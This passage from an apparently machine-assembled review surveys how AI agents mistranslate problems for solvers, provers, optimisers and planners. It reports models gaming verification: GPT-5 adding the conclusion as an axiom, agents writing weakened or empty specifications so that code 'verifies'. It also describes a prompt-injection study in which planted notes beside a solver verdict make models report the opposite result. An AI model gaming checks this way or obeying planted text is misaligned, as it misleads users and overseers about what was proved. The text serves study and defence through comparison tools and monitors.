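The translations also added premises that were not in the contract. For example, one formalisation of a clause about returning materials on request included invented permissions and obligations. Such additions can let the solver derive conclusions the contract doesn't support, whereas a missing premise tends to make it miss conclusions the contract does support.

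Wang and colleagues also asked the models to apply the solver's logic to their own formulas and report the label. All five models sometimes reported "entailed" or "contradicted" when Z3, run on the same formulas, returned "neutral". The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding the cases where Qwen's code was unusable lowers its rate to 28.6%. A reader who saw only the reported label would think a solver had established it.

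People also find the strict standard hard to apply. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a statement was entailed or neutral. Some of the models' errors may therefore be differences of interpretation.

### Rewording the request

An agent that understood a request perfectly would give it a formalisation with the same meaning however the request was worded. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) tested whether models do this by rewriting mathematical statements and their proofs in four other styles. The models had to translate each statement and its proof into Lean, and a translation counted as fully correct only if it compiled and both parts kept their meaning.

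On miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate ranged from 17.2% to 22.5% depending on the style of wording. A smaller model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, rose from 1.2% on the original wording to 12.7% on one of the paraphrases, while ProofBridge fell from 21.3% to 17.6% on the same paraphrase. No style was best for every model, so there is no simple rule for how users should word their requests.

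These averages may hide much of the effect. If rewording fixes ten translations and breaks ten others, the success rate stays the same even though twenty users would get a different result. But models can also give different answers to the same wording, so not every change is due to the paraphrase. The scores also cover statement and proof together, so they are a poor estimate of how often the statement alone is wrong.

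An earlier study, *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025), found that rewording a problem affected both compile rates and measured fidelity for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It measured fidelity by how much a formalisation's text overlapped with a reference. Text overlap is weak evidence about meaning, because equivalent formulas can look quite different, and reversing an implication changes the meaning but very little of the text.

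### People also write wrong specifications

An agent's error rate matters less if the people it replaces make just as many mistakes. The best comparison is in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), which audits CLEVER, a set of 161 short programming problems. Each has an English description and a human-written Lean specification. Three agents wrote their own specifications from the descriptions, then tried to prove them equivalent to the human ones. When a proof failed, the agent had to explain why.

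The audit found that 80 of the 161 human specifications were arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team accepted all of these findings. The agents' specifications all compiled, and most were valid, meaning they expressed a defensible reading of the description.

| Agent | Valid, simple prompt | Valid, with guidance and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 98% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 84% | 87% |
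| OpenHands with Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 76% |

These results show that human-written specifications are not always a reliable standard, but they do not prove that agents write better specifications than people. The agents judged the validity of their own work. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's results by hand, but CLEVER's creators reviewed only the findings about the benchmark. The agents could also use current tools and instructions for Lean.

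They also show why comparing an agent with a single reference, as VeriBench does, can understate its faithfulness. With the simple prompt, Claude proved only 59 of its 161 specifications equivalent to the human ones. It attributed 66 of the failures to errors in the human version alone, 22 to descriptions with more than one reasonable reading, and only 9 to errors in its own specification alone. Many of the differences in interpretation were about which inputs the function had to handle, which the English descriptions often didn't specify.

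People and agents tended to make different mistakes. In 48 of the 80 flawed human specifications, the author expressed the idea incorrectly in Lean. The most common error was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, "the alarm sounds and the valve closes" requires the alarm to sound all the time. Claude's few errors were mostly missing constraints, which are harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong.

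Verification missed many of the human errors, especially those that made a specification too weak. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed specifications, and GPT-5.4 against 33.

*Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model, formalised 58 software requirements from the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. An earlier team had formalised most of them by hand. The model's version was logically equivalent to the manual one for 46 of the 58 requirements (79%).

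Some of the differences came from the earlier team's work rather than the model's. For one system, the team had assumed that an aircraft's weight is greater than zero, which the requirements did not state and the model did not add. For another, the team had connected part of a check to a constant zero instead of to the step that adds one, which would have made the verifier ignore cases where the input exceeded 50. The model's version did not have this error.

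## What does a certificate of optimality mean when the agent wrote the model?

Agents also write optimisation models, which describe a decision such as how much to produce or which routes to drive. If the agent left out a constraint or entered a wrong price, the optimiser's proof still shows that its plan is optimal for that model. But in practice the plan may be impossible to carry out, or worse than one the optimiser rejected.

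### How an optimiser proves that no plan is better

Suppose a workshop makes x batches of product A and y batches of product B. A batch of A earns $3,000 and a batch of B earns $2,000. Each batch takes an hour of machine time, the machine is free for four hours, and there is enough raw material for two batches of A. In thousands of dollars, the problem is:

maximise 3x + 2y

subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 2, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

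The best plan is two batches of each, which earns 10. To prove that no plan earns more, the optimiser supplies a multiplier for each limit, here 2 for machine time and 1 for raw material. Multiplying each limit by its number and adding the results gives

2(x + y) + 1(x) ≤ 2(4) + 1(2)

which simplifies to 3x + 2y ≤ 10. The left side is the profit, so every plan within the limits earns at most 10. Anyone can check this by hand without trusting the optimiser.

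This technique, duality, works for any linear problem. Let c be the list of profits, and write the limits as Ax ≤ b with x ≥ 0. Any non-negative multipliers u with Aᵀu ≥ c then prove that no plan earns more than b·u. If the problem has a best plan, some such u gives a bound equal to that plan's profit.

Suppose the agent leaves the raw-material limit out of the model. The optimiser returns four batches of A and none of B, with a profit of 12. The certificate is a single multiplier of 3 on the machine-time limit. Applying it gives 3x + 3y ≤ 12, and the profit, 3x + 2y, cannot exceed 3x + 3y because y is never negative. This certificate is as valid as the correct model's. But the workshop has material for only two of the four batches, so following the plan would earn 6 instead of the correct plan's 10.

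The multipliers, which give the value of a little more of each resource, can mislead the workshop too. An extra hour of machine time is worth $2,000, but its multiplier in the faulty model is $3,000. A manager who relied on that figure might pay $2,500 for the hour and lose $500.

### Mistakes that leave the certificate valid

Here is what happens when the agent makes other mistakes in the same model.

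| Mistake | Certified plan (A, B) | Certified profit | What the workshop earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Omits the raw-material limit | 4, 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Enters 200 kg of material as 200 batches | 4, 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Swaps the two profits | 0, 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Invents a limit of one batch of A | 1, 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Minimises instead of maximising | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Part of the guarantee can still hold when the constraints are wrong. Leaving out a limit only adds options, so the certificate still proves that no real plan earns more than 12, although the workshop may be unable to carry out the certified plan. An invented limit removes options, so the workshop can still carry out the plan, but a better one may exist. If the profits are wrong, the workshop can carry out the plan but won't earn the certified profit.

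Agents often add or drop constraints, even when turning their own mathematics into code. *ORSMT* (2026) compared models' written formulations with the solver code they produced. Among the 951 pairs it could compare completely, the code added at least one restriction in 546 and omitted at least one in 415, and in some pairs it did both. These pairs come from a set of 18,204 outputs, so the rates may not be typical.

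Stronger models still make these mistakes. *FrontierOR* (2026) classified errors in programs for large optimisation problems, where typical failures included missing capacity limits. Errors in specifying constraints were the largest category for Claude Opus 4.6, at 39% of its errors. For the newer Claude Fable 5, the largest category was programming errors, at 32% of its errors.

Some agents add constraints to make the optimiser faster, but an unverified constraint can rule out the best solution. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to write solver programs for 100 scheduling, packing and similar problems, then checked the solutions on 4,577 sets of data. When the prompt also asked for efficiency, the programs sometimes included constraints that nobody had verified. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the share of returned solutions that passed the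 check fell from 84% to 68%. The share hardly changed for GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about 88% to 89% under either prompt.

Wrong data can be just as damaging, and many of the numbers come from tables rather than from the user's description. *NLData2Opt* (2026) tested whether language models could work out an optimization model's parameters from accompanying data. None of the models tested, which included Claude Opus 4.6, scored above 0.77 out of 1 for functional correctness.

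An agent may also allow fractions where only whole numbers make sense. Suppose the machine is free for only 3.5 hours. If the model allows part-batches, the optimiser returns two batches of A and one and a half of B, worth 9. If the workshop can sell only whole batches, the best plan is two of A and one of B, worth 8. The multipliers 2 and 1 prove that no plan earns more than 9, but they do not prove that 8 is the best whole-number plan. To prove that, we also need the fact that the total number of batches, x + y, must be a whole number and so is at most 3. The same multipliers then give a bound of 8. For this reason, the evaluator in *ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026), which compares optimisation models, does not accept plain duality certificates when a model has whole-number variables.

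### Removing constraints to get a plan

Suppose the workshop has also promised its customers five batches. With four hours of machine time, no plan meets every constraint, and the optimiser returns "infeasible". *OptiChat* (2025) describes how a minimal set of conflicting constraints can then guide the repair. Here that set contains the promise and the machine limit. Dropping the promise or raising the limit to five hours would make the model solvable, but the optimiser has no information that a customer might accept four batches while the machine is available for only four hours.

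Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2026) tested this kind of repair in *OptiRepair*, using supply-chain models into which they had inserted errors. They warn that relaxing a capacity limit may let one stage of the chain order ten times what it can physically handle. On average, the 22 general-purpose language models they tested made infeasible supply-chain models solvable only 27.6% of the time, and about one in four of the solvable repairs violated supply-chain theory, for example by causing wild swings in orders. The best of these language models produced a repair that was both solvable and sensible for 42.2% of the problems. Two small language models that they trained for the task did so for 81.7%, with explicit checks for sensible results built into the process.

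### Why the right optimal value can hide a wrong model

Researchers usually test these agents by running the optimiser and comparing the optimal value with a reference answer. But a wrong model can give the right value if the mistake doesn't affect the result on the test data.

For example, suppose the workshop can store only three batches of B. The best plan is still two batches of each, so a model that omits the storage limit still returns the correct value, 10. The following week, the workshop has only enough raw material for half a batch of A. The correct model now gives half a batch of A and three of B, worth 7.5. The faulty one gives half a batch of A and three and a half of B, worth 8.5, but the workshop cannot store that much B. Such errors matter because industry mostly uses reusable models whose data arrive separately, as *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie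 and colleagues, 2025) points out.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, measured how often this happens. Experts in operations research reviewed 6,292 optimisation models that 13 language models had written for 484 problems. The optimal value was right for 4,788 of them, but 580 of those (12%) still contained a mistake. The rate ranged from 1.0% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 31.1% for ORLM, an older language model fine-tuned for this kind of work. ORLM got the right value on 73% of the problems but wrote a fully correct model for only 50%.

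Of all the models the experts reviewed, 1.5% had mistakes in the objective, 9% had mistakes in the constraints, and 18% had mistakes in the variables, such as allowing fractions of a vehicle. Another 11% had code that did not match the written model, although one small language model, Qwen3-4b, accounted for more than half of those. Li and colleagues left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because the problems were too easy for them to produce enough errors, so the strongest language models probably make fewer mistakes on problems like these.

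Some modelling errors are much harder to detect from the optimal value than others. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) inserted 5,545 errors into correct models, and 24% of the errors left the optimal value unchanged. Omitting a constraint left the value unchanged 42% of the time, compared with 5% for reversing a constraint's direction and 1% for swapping "maximise" and "minimise".

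Li and Hai also tried to catch errors without a reference answer, by changing one number at a time and checking that the result moved in the right direction. For instance, more machine time should never reduce profit. These tests raised no false alarms on 326 correct models. But when the tests used only the generated model, they caught none of the omitted constraints, because nothing in the model showed that one was missing.

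A different optimal value does not prove that a model is wrong, either. *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that measures profit in another currency. In the workshop, using dollars instead of thousands of dollars changes the optimal value from 10 to 10,000 but leaves the plan the same.

Zhu and Xu compare each generated model with a reference on several properties, such as which plans it allows and how it ranks them, rather than relying on a single number. They count a difference only if a separate program can verify the evidence for it. Each language model made two attempts at each of 173 problems, for a total of 346.

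| Language model | Attempts that produced a usable model | Proved to differ from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 334 | 49 (15%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 156 | 35 (22%) |
| Qwen3.5 | 196 | 25 (13%) |

The true number of differences could be higher, because the evaluator left many comparisons undecided. Some differences may be harmless, such as a change of units. The study also recorded no strict case in which a wrong model passed a comparison of optimal values, so it has no example of the hidden errors that Li and colleagues found.

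### Benchmarks with wrong answers

The reference answers are often unreliable. Xiao and colleagues had 11 experts look for errors in seven widely used benchmarks, and at least three experts confirmed each error. Some problem descriptions had logical errors, such as a missing limit that allowed infinite profit. Others had badly defined parameters or a wrong reference answer.

Xiao and colleagues then removed the faulty problems and retested several systems. The table shows their results for GPT-4o with a simple prompt and for ORLM. The last column gives the best published scores collected in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026).

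| Benchmark | Problems with errors | GPT-4o, cleaned set | ORLM, cleaned set | Best published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | at least 26% | 61% | 74% | 97% |
| MAMO EasyLP | at least 8% | 70% | 90% | 96% |
| MAMO ComplexLP | at least 24% | 58% | 60% | 86% |
| NLP4LP | at least 22% | 74% | 76% | 89% |
| IndustryOR | at least 54% | 38% | 43% | 57% |

The last column can't be compared directly with the others, because research groups correct and filter these benchmarks differently. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* treats the published scores as optimistic upper bounds, but a wrong reference answer can also lower a score by marking a correct model as wrong. Xiao and colleagues did not retest OptiMUS, an early system that divides the work among several language-model agents, because it needs specially prepared input that most benchmarks don't provide.

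Some of the wrong answers are easy to detect automatically. NL4Opt provides both a model and an answer for each problem, and Li and Hai checked whether the two agreed. In 18 of the 207 problems they could match, the published answer was not the optimal value of the benchmark's own model, whether or not the variables had to be whole numbers.

Scores are much lower on problems closer to real use. The best published score is 31% on RetailOpt-190, which has hand-checked answers and problems in which several constraints matter at once. MIPLIB-NL contains descriptions of 223 real industrial models with between a thousand and a million variables. According to *Opti-Agent-Bench* (2026), language models fine-tuned for optimisation solved between 0% and 5.5% of them. Neither result shows how well the strongest general-purpose models at the end of 2026 would do.

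### When the tool is a planner

A classical planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Its input is usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The main part, the domain, lists the available actions, what must be true before each one (its preconditions), and what each one changes. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the goal is satisfied after the last action. A valid plan works in the domain as written, which may differ from the real world.

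*SPAR* (2025) tested language models that write such domains for drones. A planner then tried to solve problems in each generated domain, and it solved fewer as they became harder. But finding a plan shows only that the planner can execute the generated logic, so *SPAR* added two checks against a correct domain:

- **Running the generated domain's plan in the correct domain.** This can reveal a missing precondition. If the agent forgets that unlocking a door requires a key, the planner may send a robot to a locked door without one.
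- **Running a correct plan in the generated domain.** This can reveal an invented precondition. If the agent requires a key for doors that have no lock, the planner may report that no plan exists.

Both checks need a correct domain, and a user who had one would not need the agent to write it. Asking a language model to review the domain may not help much. In *Text2World* (2025), a language model judging whether generated domains had errors of meaning was right only 55% of the time, close to chance. Newer models may do better than this early 2025 result.

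Agents do better when people have already written the domain and only the goal needs translating. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six language models goals that video game testers had written in informal English. Each model translated more than 92% of them correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. If a wrong translation is still a well-formed goal, the planner can return a valid plan for something the tester did not ask for.

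## Do agents change the problem so that the tool will accept it?

When a tool rejects an agent's formula, the agent can correct the formula, report failure or change the problem. Under the engineer's rule, the valve may not be open while the pump runs unless the plant is in maintenance mode. The example controller breaks this rule in normal operation. But if the agent adds a premise that the plant is always in maintenance mode, the verifier will prove the rule, and the word "proved" doesn't show that the agent added the premise.

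*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) defines formalisation gaming as unfaithfulness that lets a proof compile when a faithful formalisation would not have. Many translation errors, such as a forgotten premise, hinder a proof instead.

The definition depends only on the outcome, not the model's intent, so an honest mistake can count. The agent's original misreading of the valve rule would count because the engineer's own rule would have failed. To find out whether agents do this systematically, researchers have to look for a pattern, such as more of these errors when a model is under pressure to produce a proof.

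### Writing the premises and the proof together

Kim and colleagues tested two 2025 models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 303 logic problems, 203 from the FOLIO dataset and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Each problem gives premises in English and a conclusion that may or may not follow from them. The model had to write the premises as Lean axioms and then prove the conclusion or its negation, or else answer "uncertain". It invented its own vocabulary for each problem, so no library of standard definitions constrained its axioms.

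In the one-pass design, the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof together, and had up to three attempts to get the file to compile. Kim and colleagues ran this design in three ways. In the first, the model chose its own answer. In the second, they told it to prove "true" once and "false" once, and let it report failure. In the third, they added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and left out the worked example of reporting failure.

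Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming, and 87% to 99% of the files compiled. Models that could choose their answer said "uncertain" on 27% to 43% of the problems, and 94% to 98% of their definite answers were right. Models told to prove a particular answer reported failure 40% to 76% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed 124 wrong answers and judged the formalisation faithful in 95.

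That last figure is hard to accept as it stands, because a valid proof from faithful premises cannot establish something that doesn't follow from them. Each of the 95 needs another explanation, such as a wrong label in the dataset, an ambiguous question, a misreported result or an error that the judge missed. The hint may also have had an effect. The judge rated 17 of 49 wrong answers unfaithful with the hint, compared with 12 of 75 without it. These numbers are small, but the difference is in the direction we would expect from gaming.

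### Locking the formalisation first

One precaution is to finish the formalisation before attempting the proof. In the two-stage design, the first call to the model wrote the axioms and the theorem, with a placeholder for the proof. The second call received that file and the original English, with instructions to write the proof without changing the axioms or the theorem.

GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of its 909 runs. Two of these involved faulty problems, and the judge classified the other 105.

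| What the second stage changed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Stated the conclusion as an axiom | 59 |
| Added common knowledge that the premises left out | 17 |
| Invented a fact | 13 |
| Introduced a contradiction | 12 |
| Made another unfaithful change | 2 |
| Made a faithful change | 2 |

GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failed attempts. On 73 problems, it added an axiom in some runs but not in others. The runs with an added axiom took 2.06 attempts on average, and those without took 1.31.

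DeepSeek-R1 altered the locked axioms in only two runs. It made its errors in the first stage, where it mistranslated premises. Both models also gave more unjustified answers than when they worked freely in one pass. On FOLIO problems where the right answer was "uncertain", GPT-5 backed a definite answer with a compiled proof 90 times, up from 13, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 55 times, up from 12.

The two models handled one problem differently. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule linking Tokyo to those Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, could not complete the proof and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain", so an added axiom does not always produce a misleading answer. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as though it referred to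 the last summer Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. The proof was then trivial, and the model's answer, "true", matched the answer key.

Separating the stages moved the problem because neither stage could fix the missing link properly. The first call never attempted the proof, so it was unlikely to detect that the place and the event were unconnected. The second call could detect the gap but could not send the formalisation back. It had to either report that it had no proof or change the locked formalisation, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this design may encourage additions. Comparing the two files reveals anything the second stage adds, but it cannot reveal a premise that was wrong from the start because it treats the first file as correct.

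The language model that served as judge didn't fill this gap. It missed DeepSeek-R1's circular translation of the Olympic premise and, in another problem, its translation of "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. When Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judged cases by hand, they found six errors that the judge had missed, as well as false alarms about logically equivalent formulas. All 50 cases had already raised a warning, such as a wrong answer or a changed axiom, so the check provides little evidence about unfaithful formalisations that happen to give the right answer.

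### When one agent writes the specification and the code

In program verification, an agent that writes both the specification and the code can make its own task easier. It can weaken a postcondition (a condition the output must meet), assume something the user never promised, or leave part of the proof as a placeholder.

A weak postcondition can look reasonable. Agarwal and colleagues found that, for one programming problem, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition requiring only that two numbers not both be even, when it should have required that they share no factor greater than 1. The pair 3 and 6 meets the weaker condition, although both are divisible by 3.

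A specification can also require almost nothing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny, the language with a built-in verifier, and converts them to Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs written for a standard set of coding tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked properties such as termination, but not whether the programs return the right result. The agent was probably following its instructions, because the example in the prompt had no postcondition either. Most of the code was correct, with 92.6% of the programs passing the basic tests, but calling it "verified" was misleading.

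Vempaty and colleagues also built a stricter system, in which every component needs a postcondition that refers to a separately written specification. Of the programs that this system fully verified, 11.5% failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. Weak specifications could be the cause, but so could errors in the conversion to Rust or in the tests. Checks on the programs' preconditions and postconditions test the specifications more directly. On the second benchmark, only 535 (41%) of the 1,316 programs that were verified and passed the hidden tests also passed these checks.

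*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on 400 tasks in C, Java, Rust and Python. Each model wrote a specification for each task, then code to meet it. A fixed program that used no language model compared each specification with a hand-written list of requirements.

| Model | Verified programs | Also met every requirement on the list | Verified against an incomplete specification |
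|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 338 | 239 | 29% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 322 | 205 | 36% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 254 | 142 | 44% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 222 | 117 | 47% |

The last column is the share of verified programs whose specification did not cover the whole list. It may be somewhat too high, because the comparison counts any specification it cannot interpret as incomplete. The gap was widest in C, where a specification must also state which memory a function may use and change. Claude Sonnet 5 verified 73 of its 100 C programs, but only 30 of those had a complete specification.

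These are mostly omissions, and there is no evidence that the models made them on purpose. But omissions still raise the verification rate. When Qian and colleagues had the models list the requirements before writing the specification, average coverage rose from 72% to 78%, but the share of programs that verified fell from 71% to 66%. For Kimi on the Rust tasks, that share fell from 91% to 60%. Comparing the two methods by verification rate alone would therefore favor the one with weaker specifications.

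Repairing the code does not fix the specification either. Qian and colleagues kept the specifications fixed and let DeepSeek V3.2 revise its C programs in response to the verifier's messages. The number of verified programs rose from 34 to 60, but only three of the 26 new ones had a complete specification. If an agent may also rewrite the specification, every retry gives it another chance to weaken it. *VeriGen-C*, a system for writing verified C programs, has a rule against such weakening. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) reports that repair improved the system's results only when the agent could not delete the parts of the specification that describe what the program does.

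Training can make agents more likely to change the problem. Developers often train models by rewarding output that a verifier accepts, so an empty specification that passes can score higher than a serious attempt that fails. *SpecRL* (2026) describes a training method that gives no reward for empty specifications, added assumptions or changes to the original code. According to the paper, a model trained without this restriction may learn to prefer empty specifications.

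Blatant cases seem to be much rarer than subtle ones. *Re:Form* (2025) analysed 115 failures of models trained to write Dafny specifications. Four specifications were trivial, 60 were weaker than the reference or otherwise missed its meaning, and the other 51 did not verify. A filter that looks only for trivial specifications would therefore have caught few of the faulty ones.

Agents can change a program's meaning even when they only have to annotate it. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), models annotated existing functions for the VeriFast verifier. They preserved the behaviour of the source code in 91% of cases and that of the preconditions and postconditions in 92%. VeriFast verified 31% of the results. These figures do not show how many of the changes helped a program to pass.

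### Fixing the statement before the proof

A Lean user can prevent an agent from weakening a theorem by keeping its statement in a trusted file, with a placeholder for the proof, and giving the agent a copy. A comparison tool then checks the agent's finished file against the trusted one.

The organisation that develops Lean maintains one such tool, Comparator. According to Reservoir's *Comparator* page, in Lean's package index, a proof that it accepts meets three conditions:

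- The theorem is the same as in the trusted file, including every definition that the theorem depends on.
- The proof uses only axioms on a permitted list.
- Lean's kernel accepts the proof when Comparator replays it.

This would have stopped GPT-5's second-stage additions if the permitted list had contained only the axioms from the first stage. DeepSeek-R1's circular proof about the Olympics would still have passed, because its mistake was already in the file the tool would have treated as trusted.

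*AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes placeholders, extra axioms and reworded theorems as common in AI-generated proofs, and compiling the file would not catch any of them. Patel (2025), in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, posted figures from SafeVerify, another comparison tool. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 produced 234 proofs that compiled without placeholders, and 203 of them passed. For Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex, 90 of 92 passed. Most of the failures occurred because the agents had used a command that relies on Lean's compiler for a calculation instead of having the kernel check it, not because they had changed the theorem. Patel noted that the agents could easily have been told to avoid this command. Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, occasionally added axioms after being told not to.

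Xin and colleagues compared Comparator and SafeVerify with their own tool, verify_proof, on 1,000 real requests.

| Tool | Median time | Decided within 10 minutes | Rechecks every declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| verify_proof | 1.0 seconds | 100% | no |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 seconds | 99.9% | yes |
| Comparator | 95.7 seconds | 93.8% | yes |

The faster tool, verify_proof, assumes that everything in the file reached Lean through the normal checks. Someone could construct a false proof to exploit this assumption, but Xin and colleagues found none in the sample. verify_proof gave the same verdict as Comparator on all 938 requests that Comparator decided, rejecting 880 and accepting only 58. With so few acceptances, verify_proof could be wrong about up to about 5% of the proofs it accepts and still show no errors in a sample like this one.

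Comparison tools can also reject good proofs. SafeVerify rejected seven submissions that verify_proof accepted, all because Lean had given different internal names to the same helper definitions. A false rejection wastes time but does not give the user a false result.

Every comparison tool depends on the agent being unable to alter the trusted file. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of unsolved problems in which the agent works in one isolated environment, Comparator runs in another, and only the text of the proof passes between them. If the agent alters its own copy of the theorem or of Lean's mathematical library, the check is unaffected. Adamczewski and Bloom must still trust Lean's kernel, Comparator and the software that isolates the submission. Comparator can also run the outside checker nanoda, so a false proof would have to pass both nanoda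 and the kernel. *h1* (2026) points out that SafeVerify users must also trust any files that the proof imports.

The same approach works for programs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models a fixed specification and asked only for the code and its proof. They also screened the output for known ways around the verifier, including some they had seen models use during the experiments. The models succeeded on 27% of the Lean tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 82% of the Dafny tasks. But a handful of the specifications in a sample the researchers inspected had trivial solutions. In some, a language model had lost part of the meaning while translating from another formal language, and in others the human author had left something out.

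The theorem is harder to fix in advance when a question asks for an unknown value, because a theorem has to make a claim. An agent asked to formalise "find the largest such number" may guess the answer and write it into the theorem. In *Sage*, Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this on 300 competition problems, nearly all of this kind. When a model wrote the whole formalisation in one step, it inserted an answer 70.9% of the time. A system that divided the work into four steps and gave feedback on meaning as well as compiler errors reduced this to 2.7%.

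Comparator lets the user instead leave the answer blank for the agent to fill in. But the agent could fill the blank by restating the question, which would make the theorem true but useless. Comparator's documentation therefore says that another reviewer, possibly a person, must always check such answers.

Someone also has to check the fixed statement. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark contains 68 conjectures from the collection of Erdős problems that Bloom maintains. Fifty of the formal statements came from an existing public library, and an AI system wrote the other 18. Bloom checked each of those 18 against the original problem, which Comparator cannot do.

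## Does the answer the user reads match the tool's result?

Even when the statement is fixed and the proof is checked, the user normally reads the agent's account of the result. Language models report a yes-or-no verdict correctly almost every time if nothing interferes, but someone who can plant text that the model reads can often make it report the opposite. Agents also misreport more complicated results, such as timeouts.

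### Planting text next to the verdict

To test only how language models narrate a result, Huang and Deng gave them verdicts known to be correct. They generated small formulas with 8 or 10 true-or-false variables, and the solver Z3 decided each one. A separate program then checked the verdict, either by testing the values Z3 had found or by trying every combination. Each model received the question, the formula, the verified verdict and the rule for interpreting it. It had to explain the result and end with two lines, the first giving the verdict and the second stating whether the property holds.

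Huang and Deng tested five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. Without planted text, four of them made no mistakes, and Llama-3.1-8B gave the wrong conclusion in 4 of 240 answers.

Huang and Deng then added text that contradicted the verdict, either inside the formula or in a note beside the verdict. An attacker could do the same if the formula or the notes around it came from an untrusted document. With the added text, the models gave the wrong conclusion in 295 of 480 answers (61%). A warning in the system prompt to distrust the formula and notes and rely on the verified verdict reduced this to 68 answers (14%). In a separate test without added text, the user claimed to have worked out the opposite answer by hand.

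| Model | Contradicted the verdict when the user disagreed | Wrong conclusion with planted text | Wrong conclusion with planted text and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0% | 91% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 17% | 81% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 54% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | timed out | 53% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23% | 28% | 1% |

gpt-oss-20B, which never gave in to the user, was the most vulnerable to planted text. The most effective text was a polite note, which worked 71% of the time, so a filter for blatant commands would not be enough. An attacker who knows about the warning can also write text to counter it. Huang and Deng tried two such texts, which inverted 43% and 22% of the conclusions despite the warning.

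These percentages show that the attack can work, but they do not predict how often it would succeed against a deployed agent. The models are much smaller than the best ones available at the end of 2026, and each model received each text only 24 times. The experiments also cover only yes-or-no questions and assume that the formula is faithful.

### What a monitor has to compare

Suppose the verifier finds that the plant's controller breaks the engineer's rule about the valve and the pump. It returns "satisfiable", meaning that a violation exists, so the rule fails. An agent can quote this verdict correctly but tell the user that the rule holds, or it can get both the verdict and the conclusion wrong. The table shows which answers three possible monitors would accept.

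| Agent's answer | Compares quoted verdict with real verdict | Compares conclusion with quoted verdict | Compares conclusion with real verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Satisfiable, so the rule fails" | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| "Satisfiable, so the rule holds" | accepts | **rejects** | **rejects** |
| "Unsatisfiable, so the rule holds" | **rejects** | accepts | **rejects** |

Huang and Deng prove that a monitor can catch every inversion without false alarms only if it compares the stated conclusion with the one that follows from the real verdict. A monitor that compares only the quoted and real verdicts cannot distinguish the first answer from the second, because both quote the verdict correctly. A monitor that checks only the agent's answer cannot detect that the last answer is wrong, because it would be faithful if the verdict had been "unsatisfiable". Using both monitors would catch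 every inversion but also flag an answer that misquotes the verdict and still reaches the right conclusion.

In the experiment, 57% of the inverted answers still quoted the correct verdict. A monitor that checked only the quoted verdict would have accepted a wrong conclusion in about 35% of all answers with planted text. The warning reduced this to about 7%, but 53% of the remaining inverted answers still quoted the correct verdict, so they were hardly any easier to detect.

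### Computing the conclusion instead

A monitor that makes the right comparison has already computed the correct conclusion, so it can print that conclusion in place of the language model's. Huang and Deng call this enforcement: a short program applies the reading rule to the verified verdict and replaces the model's conclusion with the result. If the formula is faithful and the checker is sound, the printed conclusion is always correct, and planted text cannot change it.

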